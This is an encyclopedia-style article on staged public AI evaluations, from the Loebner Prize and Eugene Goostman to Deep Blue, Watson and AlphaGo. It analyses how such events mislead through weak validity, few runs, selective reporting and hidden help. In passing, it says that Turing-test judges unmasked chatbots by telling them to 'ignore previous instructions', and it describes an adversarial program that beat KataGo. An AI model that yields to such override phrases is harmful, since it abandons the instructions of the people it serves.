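# AI evaluations staged for the public and their influence on beliefs about AI

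## What separates a public show of AI from a test of AI

A public evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is a test of an AI system that a wide audience can watch or join. The practice goes back at least to 1991, when judges at the first Loebner Prize contest exchanged typed messages with hidden programs and people and guessed which was which. Since then, companies and universities have set machines against champions at chess, quiz shows and Go, filmed robots at work, asked the public to vote on chatbots' answers, and given software real money to trade or a real shop to run. These events reach people who don't read technical papers, and the organiser often has a product to sell or money to raise.

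In *Constructing Capabilities*, a 2024 study of how the industry tests its models, Grill calls such tests "performative enactments". Grill argues that a test can teach its makers something about a system and also convince other people, and so win attention, scientific standing and investment. A viewer usually can't tell how much each purpose shaped the event on the screen.

### The terms

An *evaluation* is any procedure meant to find out what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It is a *public evaluation* if its organizers designed it for a wide audience to watch or join, either while it runs or when they announce it.

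A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. An optician's letter chart is similar, because everyone reads the same letters from the same distance and the optician counts the lines they can read.

In a *demonstration*, a presenter shows a system at work, live or recorded, and chooses both the task and the conditions, just as someone selling a knife chooses the tomatoes he slices with it. A *contest* allows less of that freedom, because several competitors face the same task under rules they know in advance, and somebody wins. An *arena* is an ongoing public contest that ranks AI models by votes, games or profits and updates the ranking as results come in. A well-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers.

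A model's *harness* is the software around it that supplies its information, tools, memory and permitted actions. Two pupils of equal ability will get different marks in an arithmetic exam if only one of them has a calculator. Similarly, a chatbot may play better chess if its harness supplies the position of every piece at every move. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, even when the headline mentions only the model.

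### Experiment and display

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays in a 1988 paper, "Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity". People run an experiment because they do not know what will happen, and afterwards they may well disagree about whether the experimenter did it properly. A performer rehearses a display until it works. Physicists have a similar pair of terms, and *Discovery experiments and demonstration experiments* (Berry and Popescu, 2023) treats the two kinds of experiment as philosophically very different.

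An audience can mistake a display for an experiment. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says that in science "distance lends enchantment," meaning that the further someone stands from the work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks. His two examples in 1988 were both crashes from 1984.

On 17 July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a driverless train at about 100 miles an hour into a flask, the 48-tonne steel container it used to move spent nuclear fuel by rail. MPs, trade unionists and local councillors had told the Board that people did not understand its safety record. The Board's papers for the day, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), list box lunches, viewing stands and a running commentary for guests. They also say openly that the crash was "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise". Tests on scale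 models, in which the container always stayed intact and leaked no water, had already given the Board "total confidence" that the flask would survive.

The flask survived the crash. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, an engineering review by Tso, Vince and Young (2007), estimates that the flask lost at most about half a litre of water, close to the limit of what the pressure gauge could detect. More than 300 reporters and photographers watched the crash, and within a day hundreds of millions of people had seen it on television. *Crash!*, by Collins and Pinch (2002), quotes the Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras that people who still doubted were "not going to be convinced by anything".

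But the crash was a milder test than one the Board had already carried out. Four months earlier it had dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto an unyielding anvil, a test specified in the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Tso and colleagues give the peak force in that drop as 75 meganewtons. In the train crash it was 29, or roughly 40% as much. The Board had predicted in its own data pack that the peak force would be about half the drop test's. The train crash also did not test the flask's resistance to fire. The rules require a flask to withstand half an hour at 800°C, which the Board assessed by calculation.

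None of this is evidence that the flask was unsafe. In the terms above, the nine-metre drop is a benchmark, with the same height and kind of target for every design in every country, and it isn't designed to look like an accident. The train crash was a demonstration, but engineers did learn from it. Instruments on board let them compare the official test with a realistic accident, and the official test was harsher. That is a good reason to trust the rules, but viewers could hardly have learned it from the pictures.

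The other crash took place in California on 1 December. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA flew an old Boeing 720 by remote control into steel posts meant to tear its wings open. Its tanks held anti-misting kerosene, a jet fuel with an additive meant to stop spilled fuel from forming the fine mist that feeds a fireball. Small-scale tests had gone well, and the team had made 14 flights with safety pilots aboard. According to Time's *A jet crashes on purpose*, the project cost $11.8 million and the Secretary of Transportation watched the crash.

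The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) records that an engine on the aircraft's left wing struck the ground about 410 feet short of the mark, with the nose pointing 13 degrees to the left. The plan allowed errors of 125 feet and one degree. A steel post then destroyed an engine on the right wing and cut its fuel and oil lines, and flames swept over the fuselage.

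The two agencies that ran the event disagree about whether the additive weakened the fire. According to the FAA, the wrecked engine lay where the fuel was pouring out, so the fuel burned before the additive could do much. But the fire over the fuselage died down within nine seconds and left the paint markings legible, and the agency credited the additive with weakening it. The later fire in the cabin came from fuel that entered through holes cut by the posts. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), a fact sheet, concludes instead that the fuel was ineffective in reducing either the spread or the intensity of the fire. One crash cannot settle the disagreement, because there was no second airliner crashed at the same angle with ordinary fuel for comparison.

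So an event planned as a display had become an experiment, and people disagreed about what the result meant. In its summary of the whole programme, *Antimisting-fuel research and development for commercial aircraft*, the FAA still judged the goal achievable and saw no technically insurmountable problems, but it gave up trying to make airlines use the additive.

### Four ways a result can mislead

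**Weak construct validity.** Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability its publisher says it measures. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported a score of 90% under the heading "general", against 86.4% for a rival from OpenAI. Grill points out that the figure came from a single benchmark, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects called Massive Multitask Language Understanding. A high score on this exam is evidence of wide knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the model can run an office for a week, which a reader might fairly expect of something "general". The score may also overstate the model's knowledge, because some questions contain errors and a model whose training data included the answers can recall them. Games and shops raise the same difficulty. Winning at chess shows that a machine can play chess, but any claim about its other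 abilities needs a separate argument.

**Too few runs.** Suppose that a robot succeeds at a task 30% of the time and that its makers film up to ten attempts, stopping when they have a good one. Each attempt fails with probability 0.7. If the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.7^10, which is about 0.03. The chance of at least one perfect take is therefore

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97,

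or about 97%. A much better robot, one that succeeds 90% of the time, would get its perfect take almost without fail. Since both robots nearly always produce the film, the film gives a viewer almost no help in telling which of them is on the screen.

A demonstration provides better evidence if the makers announce a single attempt beforehand and show it whatever happens. The better robot then passes 90% of the time and the worse one 30%, so a success triples the odds that the robot is the better one. That evidence is still weak. Even ten successes in ten announced attempts would happen about one time in twenty with a robot whose true success rate was only 74%.

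Each of the 1984 crashes was staged only once. After the Boeing 720 burned, the FAA set out to reproduce the impact conditions in laboratory and field tests, and to find from old accident reports what share of survivable crashes had resembled this one. Both were the right remedies, because more runs show how much the result varies and accident records show whether the run the public saw was typical.

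**Selective reporting** means publishing the favourable runs, tasks or model versions and leaving out the rest. The discarded takes in the robot example are one form of it, but running many trials doesn't prevent it. A company can test twenty versions of a model thousands of times each and publish the best, or it can pick the one task its system handles well, as critics said of the launch video for the programming agent Devin. Neither requires falsifying anything. Grill notes that the same system can get very different scores depending on the metric, how the testers combine results, and the wording of the prompts (the instructions given to the model). Someone who makes those choices after seeing the scores can do a lot to improve the reported result. Readers can judge how much a company has done this only if it says what else it tried.

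**Hidden human help.** A NASA pilot flew the Boeing 720 from a console on the ground, with nobody on board, and the agencies said so openly. If they hadn't, and had kept the console out of the footage, viewers could have thought the airliner was flying itself. Viewers may make the same mistake about a robot under *remote operation*, which means a person is controlling it from a distance. Human help can also be slighter, such as rewording a request until a chatbot gets it right, restarting a stalled program, or choosing the best of five answers.

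People also shape a model before anyone shows it to the public. Grill describes the subcontractors, many of them badly paid, who rate and correct chatbots' answers during development. Few customers know about this work. It is a reason to be careful with claims that a machine taught itself, but it does not spoil a test in the way an operator does, because a customer who buys the product gets the effects of the training but not the person controlling the robot.

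### What to ask of each event

Four questions apply to every such event, whether it is a chat contest from 1991 or a shop that software runs in 2026.

Grill sees a conflict of interest across the industry, because the companies that profit from a technology also control much of its testing. In one of Grill's examples, a paper by Microsoft researchers described a chatbot model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily, as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Critics answered that outsiders lacked the data to check this claim. A result can be true even if the tester had an interest in it. The Central Electricity Generating Board had every reason to want its flask to survive a crash, and the flask did survive. But such an interest makes it more important to know who chose the test conditions.

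What did the organisers measure, and how well? Here the four faults come in, together with the harness and the number of attempts.

Qualifications tend to get lost when the press and investors take up a demonstration. The Board printed its comparison with the drop test in the data pack, where reporters could find it, but worldwide coverage focused on the collision.

A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation that tests AI systems it did not build and whose income does not depend on the result. It is best placed to test a system more closely after a public show. Its findings usually come out after the audience has stopped paying attention, and for some shows nobody has done the later test.

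## Turing-test contests: the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and then says which is which. The judge may ask about anything. Turing thought that if judges cannot tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

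In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This is a much easier standard than the game sets, because a judge who can't tell the two apart will be right only 50% of the time. Much of the argument about the 2014 contest was over which figure counts as a pass.

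### The first Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, turned Turing's imitation game into an annual contest. The first took place on 8 November 1991 at Boston's Computer Museum, and its organisers billed it as the first real Turing test. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

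A committee led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett spent almost two years on the rules. Its members knew no program of the time had a chance of winning the game as Turing had described it, so they made the game easier. Each conversation had a single topic, which the entrant chose, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and made sure none had special expertise in computer science.

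On the day of the contest, some of the rented computers failed, so two people instead of four competed with the six programs. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines. An audience followed the conversations on screens around an auditorium, with live commentary.

Each judge ranked the eight contestants, six programs and two people, from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500. Loebner had reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test. On average the judges ranked both people above every program, but five of the ten judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare,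 for a machine. At least one of them thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

One newspaper's headline was "Computer fools half of human panel". Weintraub's program did fool half the judges, but the judges got only eight of their sixty decisions about programs wrong (13%). The scoring may have caused some of these errors. The judges knew that at least two contestants were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were, so a judge who mistook a person for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a person. Robert Epstein, who directed the contest, answered that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases. Weintraub then advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test", and apparently stopped only when Dennett threatened to sue.

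The 1992 contest was similar. Education Week (1993) lists abortion, custom cars, martial arts and pets among the topics, and several judges again mistook a program for a person.

### Shieber's critique and Loebner's reply

Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as his topic. His program used the methods of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that turned the user's words into questions and fell back on stock phrases. These methods produce a lot of nonsense, which a judge expects in whimsical conversation. Shieber calls this trick "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts could not tell them from those of real patients, because real patients also ignored questions and changed the subject.

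The rule against trickery made the contest an even weaker test. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program as a machine. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, then suggested asking the same question several times. The rules prohibited both. So the score had poor construct validity even as a measure of conversation, because it depended heavily on how good an excuse the programmer had found for bad answers.

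Shieber also argued that the prize could not direct research, and compared it with one that did. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. The basic science already existed, but almost nobody was working on the problem, and a team won in 1977. Shieber then imagined a prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492 and awarded every year. The first winner would have had springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, everyone else would have built bigger springs, and after 25 years the organisers would have announced that flight had made no progress. Epstein had concluded from the 1991 contest that little had changed since ELIZA. Many researchers seem to have stayed away for reasons like Shieber's. Zimmer (1992) reports in Discover that the contest drew few more entries than the six it accepted.

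In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner answered that he had wanted to advance AI and to develop the test itself, which people had discussed for decades but nobody had formally tried. He also wanted to see whether one person with a modest prize could stimulate a whole field. He was not worried that the early winners were primitive, because he thought their faults would encourage others to enter. In response to the comparison with trying to fly using springs, he thought that a dependable annual prize gave people time for long-term work, and that a serious effort to fly with springs might at least have made horse-drawn coaches more comfortable.

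The point about coaches is fair, since research often proves useful somewhere unexpected. The point about time is weaker. Each year's money went to the best program of that year, so someone ten years from a real advance would have lost every year to a program with better tricks. Jason Hutchens, who entered two programs in 1996, called his account of the contest *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997). Loebner recalls in a 2001 email, *Re: Turing Test question*, that the members of the prize committee had resigned en masse. He later made a smaller claim for the contest, telling readers of Salon (2003) that it was "one measure of intelligence".

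### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

On 6 and 7 June 2014, the University of Reading held a bigger contest at the Royal Society in London. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Thirty judges, including an actor who had played a robot on television, tested five programs. In each test, a judge had five minutes to exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden program side by side. Each judge tested each program once and could discuss any topic, which addressed one of the complaints about the 1991 contest.

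The winning program, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine writing in a foreign language. One of its creators, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age can claim to know anything but isn't expected to know everything. When a judge asked what he was aware of at that moment, Eugene said he would rather not talk about it and asked about the judge's profession. PARRY had used the same tactic, posing as a patient to make its evasions plausible.

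The next day the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time, and Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Kevin Warwick, who organised the event with Huma Shah, said the milestone would "go down in history as one of the most exciting". The first version of the release called Eugene a "supercomputer". The university later corrected this, but the copy that Phys.org published, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), still has the word.

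Many newsrooms repeated the claim. Knight Science Journalism, a programme at MIT that reviewed the coverage, quotes the Washington Post's headline, "A computer just passed the Turing Test in landmark trial". *Russian Bot First Ever to Pass Turing Test* (Eremenko, 2014), an article in a Moscow newspaper, also treated the result as settled, though one of Eugene's creators told the newspaper that the chatbot had not yet proved to be sentient.

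Critics challenged the claim within a day. On 9 June Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014) pointed out that Eugene was an ordinary chatbot and that another one, Cleverbot, had reportedly convinced 59% of its judges three years earlier. At the Royal Society Cleverbot came last, with 7%, which shows how much these figures depend on the set-up. The same day the Verge, a technology site, added the word "allegedly" to its headline. The BBC's *Computer AI passes Turing test in 'world first'* eventually quoted several critics, including Loebner, who said that Eugene had finished behind seven other programs in his own contest, where the conversations lasted 25 minutes. The BBC kept "world first" in the headline when it revised the story two weeks later.

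Shieber's *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, published on 10 June 2014, argues mainly that the 30% figure comes from Turing's prediction and was never a pass mark, and that five minutes is too short. A judge at the event told Shieber that delays in the system left time for only four or five exchanges with each contestant. Warwick and Shah defended the figure in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015). They argue that the prediction is the only place where Turing gave numbers, and that he later said a machine would pass if it fooled "a considerable portion of a jury", which makes 30% a possible reading. But they also write, as few readers of the June headlines would have guessed, that passing has no relationship with human-like intelligence beyond the ability to fool some people in a short conversation.

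The organisers' records contain a more serious problem, which the first critics couldn't have found because the transcripts were not yet public. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) prints the ten conversations that made up the 33%, with each judge's verdict. Judges could answer "human", "machine" or "unsure", and in these ten conversations six called Eugene human and four were unsure. So Eugene convinced only six of the thirty judges, or 20%, that it was human, and would have failed the test as the university described it to the press. The paper uses a different rule, under which a program scores whenever the judge fails to identify it as a machine. Even under that rule, Eugene passed by a single judge, since nine out of thirty would have been exactly 30%.

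### A controlled test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the same kind of game as an experiment. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Each judge talked to a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Judges could not answer "unsure", so a program that nobody can tell from a person should win half its games. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

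The study tested two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied recent news and the rules of the game. The other added the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, the study included ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, without the persona. The testing software delayed the programs' messages to imitate typing.

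| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

*Share of games in which the judge chose the program as the human, from Jones and Bergen.*

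ELIZA won only 23% of its games, so the judges could tell people from a weak program. If they had been bored and guessing, ELIZA would have won about half. Their failure with GPT-4.5 was therefore due to the model. Guessing also cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, which means that judges preferred the model to the real person nearly three times out of four. The result held in both groups.

At the Royal Society, three judges rated Eugene as more human than the person beside it, twenty rated the person as more human, and seven put both in the same category. If those seven are split evenly, Eugene's win rate by this standard is about 22%, almost the same as ELIZA's in 2025. The comparison is rough because there were only thirty games and the judges were different, but it supports Shieber's view that Eugene was nothing new. The programs that did pass came from companies building general language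 models rather than from twenty years of contest entries, as Shieber's story about the springs would lead one to expect.

The evidence for LLaMa is weaker. Jones and Bergen count it as a pass because its win rate was not significantly below 50% in either group. But it won only 49 of its 108 games with the undergraduates, a result that could also come from a program that judges identify slightly more than half the time.

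The persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate from 36% to 73%. The researchers had picked it as the best of five prompts in an earlier trial. They avoided selective reporting by running new games with new people, rather than publishing the trial's scores as the result, and by also reporting the version without the persona. The 73% therefore reflects both GPT-4.5 and its instructions.

The persona's effect is harder to determine. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can keep a program from looking like a machine but cannot win a direct comparison with a real person. Their argument would be more persuasive if the games had been longer, because style may be enough to win a short conversation. A typical game had eight messages in all, and judges most often explained their choice by style, such as a typo. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

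The experiment also provides little evidence about intelligence in Turing's sense. He expected judges to ask about chess and arithmetic, but they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games and made small talk in 61%. The judges who did best said something bizarre or told a contestant to ignore its previous instructions, which the 1991 Loebner rules would have forbidden. Judges were also unusually accurate when they decided a contestant was human because it didn't know something. In 1991, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human contestant, for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare, and the model's persona prompt included an instruction to avoid showing too much knowledge.

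Jones and Bergen did not reward judges for guessing correctly or specifically recruit experts. Judges who knew more about language models did no better than the rest, but the researchers suggest that longer games, specialist judges or prizes for accuracy might change the result.

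## Machines against champions: Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo

When a company sets its machine against a champion at an established game, the rules settle who won, whereas a judge in a Turing-test contest has to decide what counts as human. The champion also badly wants to win. Three such matches drew very large audiences. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM's quiz system Watson played two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, and AlphaGo, a program by Google's London company DeepMind, played the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

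### Deep Blue and the missing logs

The 1997 match was the third between Kasparov, the world chess champion, and machines built by the same team. He easily beat the first machine, Deep Thought, in two fast games in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). In February 1996 he lost one game to Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. The rematch, six games at normal tournament speed, ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in New York. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the last in 19 moves to take the match 3½–2½.

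IBM paid for the match and controlled almost all of its conditions. According to IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, the team prepared for the rematch by improving the machine's evaluation of positions, hiring more grandmasters as advisers and developing methods to disguise its strategy. IBM's grandmasters could study Kasparov's whole career, but he had no recent games by the machine to study. The rules also let the team alter the program between games. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes his opponent as a computer plus the people who reprogrammed it.

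The last game shows how much this could matter. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov allowed a strong knight sacrifice, apparently assuming that the line was not among the machine's stored openings. Miguel Illescas, one of IBM's grandmasters, said years later that the team had entered that move on the morning of the game. The rules allowed this, but it means the harness included several strong chess players.

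The most bitter argument was about the second game. Deep Blue played more patiently than Kasparov expected from a computer, and he resigned in a position he might have drawn. He suspected that a person had intervened and asked for the logs, the machine's record of its calculations. IBM did not give them to him during the match, though it later put them on the web. No evidence of a human move has ever emerged. Still, the logs were the obvious way to rule out human help, and IBM could have given them to a neutral referee each evening with little effort.

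Kasparov's suspicion also affected his play. Digital Trends reports that one move he took for a sign of superior intelligence was a fallback the program used when it could find nothing useful to do. Wei's *Chasm of comprehension* quotes him telling reporters, "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid." He asked for another match, but IBM declined and retired the machine, so nobody could find out how it would have done against a calmer Kasparov or a different grandmaster.

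### Watson and the buzzer

*Jeopardy!* is an American television quiz in which the host reads a clue and three contestants race to press a buzzer for the right to answer. A wrong answer costs money. Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else. They played two games, broadcast on the evenings of 14 to 16 February 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

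The producers recorded the match at IBM's research centre north of New York City. They left out clues that depended on sound or pictures, because Watson could process neither. Watson had no internet connection and received each clue as electronic text when the words appeared on the screen for Jennings and Rutter. The organisers drew the clues from material written for ordinary games to stop the show's writers from targeting the machine's weak points.

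Watson gained less from receiving the clues as text than from its speed on the buzzer. Contestants must wait until the host finishes reading the clue, when a staff member activates the buzzers and a light comes on. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for a quarter of a second. People take about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so the best players ignore it and time their press by the host's voice, which they sometimes misjudge. Watson received the activation signal electronically and pressed a real buzzer with a mechanical plunger in about a hundredth of a second. If it had already found an answer with high enough confidence, it nearly always buzzed first.

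When all three contestants knew the answer to a clue, Watson would usually win the money because it pressed the buzzer faster. A machine that knew only as much as Jennings could therefore have beaten him comfortably, and the dollar totals do not separate Watson's knowledge from its speed on the buzzer. IBM's practice records are better evidence. Watson won 71% of 55 earlier games against people who had reached the show's Tournament of Champions. That is a strong result over many more games, though buzzer speed still contributed to it, and it suggests that the televised rout made Watson look stronger than it was.

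Watson's errors were also informative. In the category "U.S. Cities", it answered "Toronto" to a question about Chicago's airports. Its confidence in the answer was low, and it had bet only $947.

### AlphaGo in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The game has so many possible positions that Deep Blue's method of searching ahead very quickly had never produced a program that could seriously challenge a professional. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in private. DeepMind published the result in January 2016 and announced that Lee Sedol would play the program in March. "I am confident that I can win, at least this time," Lee said in a statement printed in the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016). Experts thought he might win, according to Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*.

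The match ran from 9 to 15 March at a hotel in Seoul. The players were to complete all five games whatever the score. AlphaGo won the first three, Lee won the fourth and AlphaGo won the fifth. DeepMind gave the $1 million prize to charities, including UNICEF, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

DeepMind chose the opponent, the hardware and the version of the program. Lee could study the program's games against Fan Hui, but these were a poor guide because the version he faced ran on different hardware and had trained on professional as well as amateur games (Minocher, 2024, *The technological drama of AI*). But DeepMind froze the program before the first game, so Lee, unlike Kasparov, did not have to play a program that had been repaired overnight.

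DeepMind had little control over how the match unfolded. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move broke the conventions of Go. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher who was watching from the London office, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that he grasped how unexpected the move was only when he saw articles and even T-shirts about it. In the fourth game, Lee found an equally surprising move. AlphaGo played badly afterwards and lost in front of a worldwide audience, a defeat that a company would have cut from a promotional film.

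### What the scores measured

These matches were good tests of how well the machines played. The rules were older than the machines, and the sponsors could not change them after seeing a result. The opponents were among the best in the world and were trying to win, so nobody could rehearse the outcome. *Jeopardy!* was the weakest test of the three because of the buzzer, but Watson still had to give correct answers to clues it had not seen.

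The matches were small tests, though. Deep Blue won two of the three games in 1997 that were not drawn, and a machine only as strong as the champion would have done at least that well half the time. The match showed for the first time that a computer could beat the champion over six games, but it left open whether the computer was the better player. AlphaGo's 4–1 win in Seoul is more persuasive, but a player equal to its opponent would still win at least four games out of five with probability 6/32, or about 19%.

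Later games settled both questions. According to Minocher, a later version of AlphaGo played 60 online games against professionals under the name Master and won them all. A program with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only about one time in twenty. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. In chess, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 in 2006 to a program running on an ordinary desktop computer.

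Closer testing also found a weakness that no champion had exposed. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a publicly available Go program stronger than any human. It won nearly all its games by steering KataGo into positions with large encircled groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games. AlphaGo had been retired by then, so nobody knows whether it had the same weakness. Beating every professional shows how a program performs against people who play like professionals, but does not guarantee that it can cope with an opponent who plays very strangely.

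### From one game to everything else

The serious error was the further step of inferring general intelligence from skill at a game. Some of it was just headline writing. Fortune's report on the first game was titled *Google Brain 1, Human Brain 0* (Darrow, 2016). The Independent wrote that AlphaGo had beaten "the best human in the world", but Gleiser objects in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?* that one rating system ranked Lee fifth. Such reporting predates the term "artificial intelligence". Cook (2018), in *A Basic Lack of Understanding*, compares the 2016 coverage with a Telegraph headline from January 1950 about a prototype calculating machine, "ACE may be fastest brain".

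The sponsors also encouraged the step, since a company that has spent years on a board game needs to explain why. Minocher uses the term "spectacular intelligence", borrowed from an earlier study of Deep Blue, for the reputation a machine gains by performing well in front of an approving public. The sponsor presents the performance as preparation for something else so that the public won't dismiss it as a mere game. IBM spoke of new medicines, DNA and managing nuclear arsenals, and in its history of Deep Blue it still credits the underlying technology with advances in drug discovery and financial risk.

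Deep Blue was a parallel computer, a type of machine useful for many kinds of calculation. But its strength at chess came from chips designed for the game and from knowledge that grandmasters had helped to put in, neither of which would help a bank price a loan. The win showed that IBM could build a fast machine for a problem with exact rules. Customers who wanted a machine for another purpose would still have had to test that machine.

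Some onlookers saw the problem at the time. Irpan (2016), who posted notes after each of Lee's games, complained after the first that people were already predicting a 5–0 score and general AI within a few years. Lee disproved the first prediction four days later by winning a game. Five games of Go provide very little evidence about when general AI will arrive, so the second prediction was a bad inference even if it turns out to be correct.

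DeepMind's forecasts have fared better than IBM's. In January 2016 its scientists predicted that programs would improve phone assistants, help with medical diagnosis and eventually work with researchers. The company's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, later earned its makers a share of a Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold was a different system from AlphaGo, and biologists did not have to rely on Lee Sedol's defeat as evidence. They trusted AlphaFold because it did extremely well in a blind contest on proteins whose shapes the entrants did not know.

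### IBM's publicity and Watson's patients

IBM gained attention from Deep Blue. It published a 55-minute film of the highlights, which the Computer History Museum catalogues as *IBM Deep Blue Kasparov rematch* (1997). A much-repeated estimate values the free publicity at $500 million. Such figures generally reflect what the same amount of news coverage would have cost as advertising, and they don't measure its effect on sales.

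IBM's shares also rose, and in May 1997 they passed the record they had set in 1987. The market was rising that spring, and IBM was buying back billions of dollars of its own stock and preparing a two-for-one split. Any estimate of Deep Blue's contribution to the gain has to exclude the effects of these factors, which people who credit the match usually leave out.

IBM tried to sell the system it had shown on television. On 17 February 2011, the day after the final episode, it announced a partnership with the speech-recognition company Nuance to bring Watson into medicine, and expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. The argument was attractive because doctors have far more to read than they have time for, and Watson could process a great deal of text and rank possible answers by confidence.

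MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began work in 2012 on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, starting with leukaemia. By the time the University of Texas System audited the project in 2016, the hospital had spent about $62 million, and the adviser had not entered clinical use. IBM's support ended that September. The auditors examined contracts and spending, and said they were not judging the science. Part of the trouble was administrative, because the hospital had switched to an electronic records system that the adviser did not work with. This failure alone therefore does not prove that the technology could not have worked.

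Watson for Oncology, a second product, gives more direct evidence. IBM developed it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries. According to internal IBM slides that reached the press in 2018, it had made unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations and had been trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones.

Watson's *Jeopardy!* score had some construct validity as a measure of finding facts in text, but it was a poor guide to the clinical judgement IBM was selling. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer that somebody has already written down, and contestants learn within seconds whether their answer was right. In medicine, patients' files are full of abbreviations and gaps, doctors may disagree about the best treatment, and the outcome can take years to appear.

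In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions for the division. Much of the business it sold was data and medical-imaging software from those acquisitions, so the price does not measure the value of the system that beat Jennings.

### The pledge in Seoul and the plan in Beijing

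AlphaGo's political effects are hard to measure, but their timing is clear. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's remark that many people had spent the evening drinking. On Thursday 17 March, two days after the match ended, President Park Geun-hye called a hurried meeting with AI experts, and the government said it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on the AI industry by 2020. HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* reports that Park described AlphaGo as a wake-up call. According to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*, Samsung, Hyundai and four other large companies agreed to join a new research centre and contribute about 3 billion won each.

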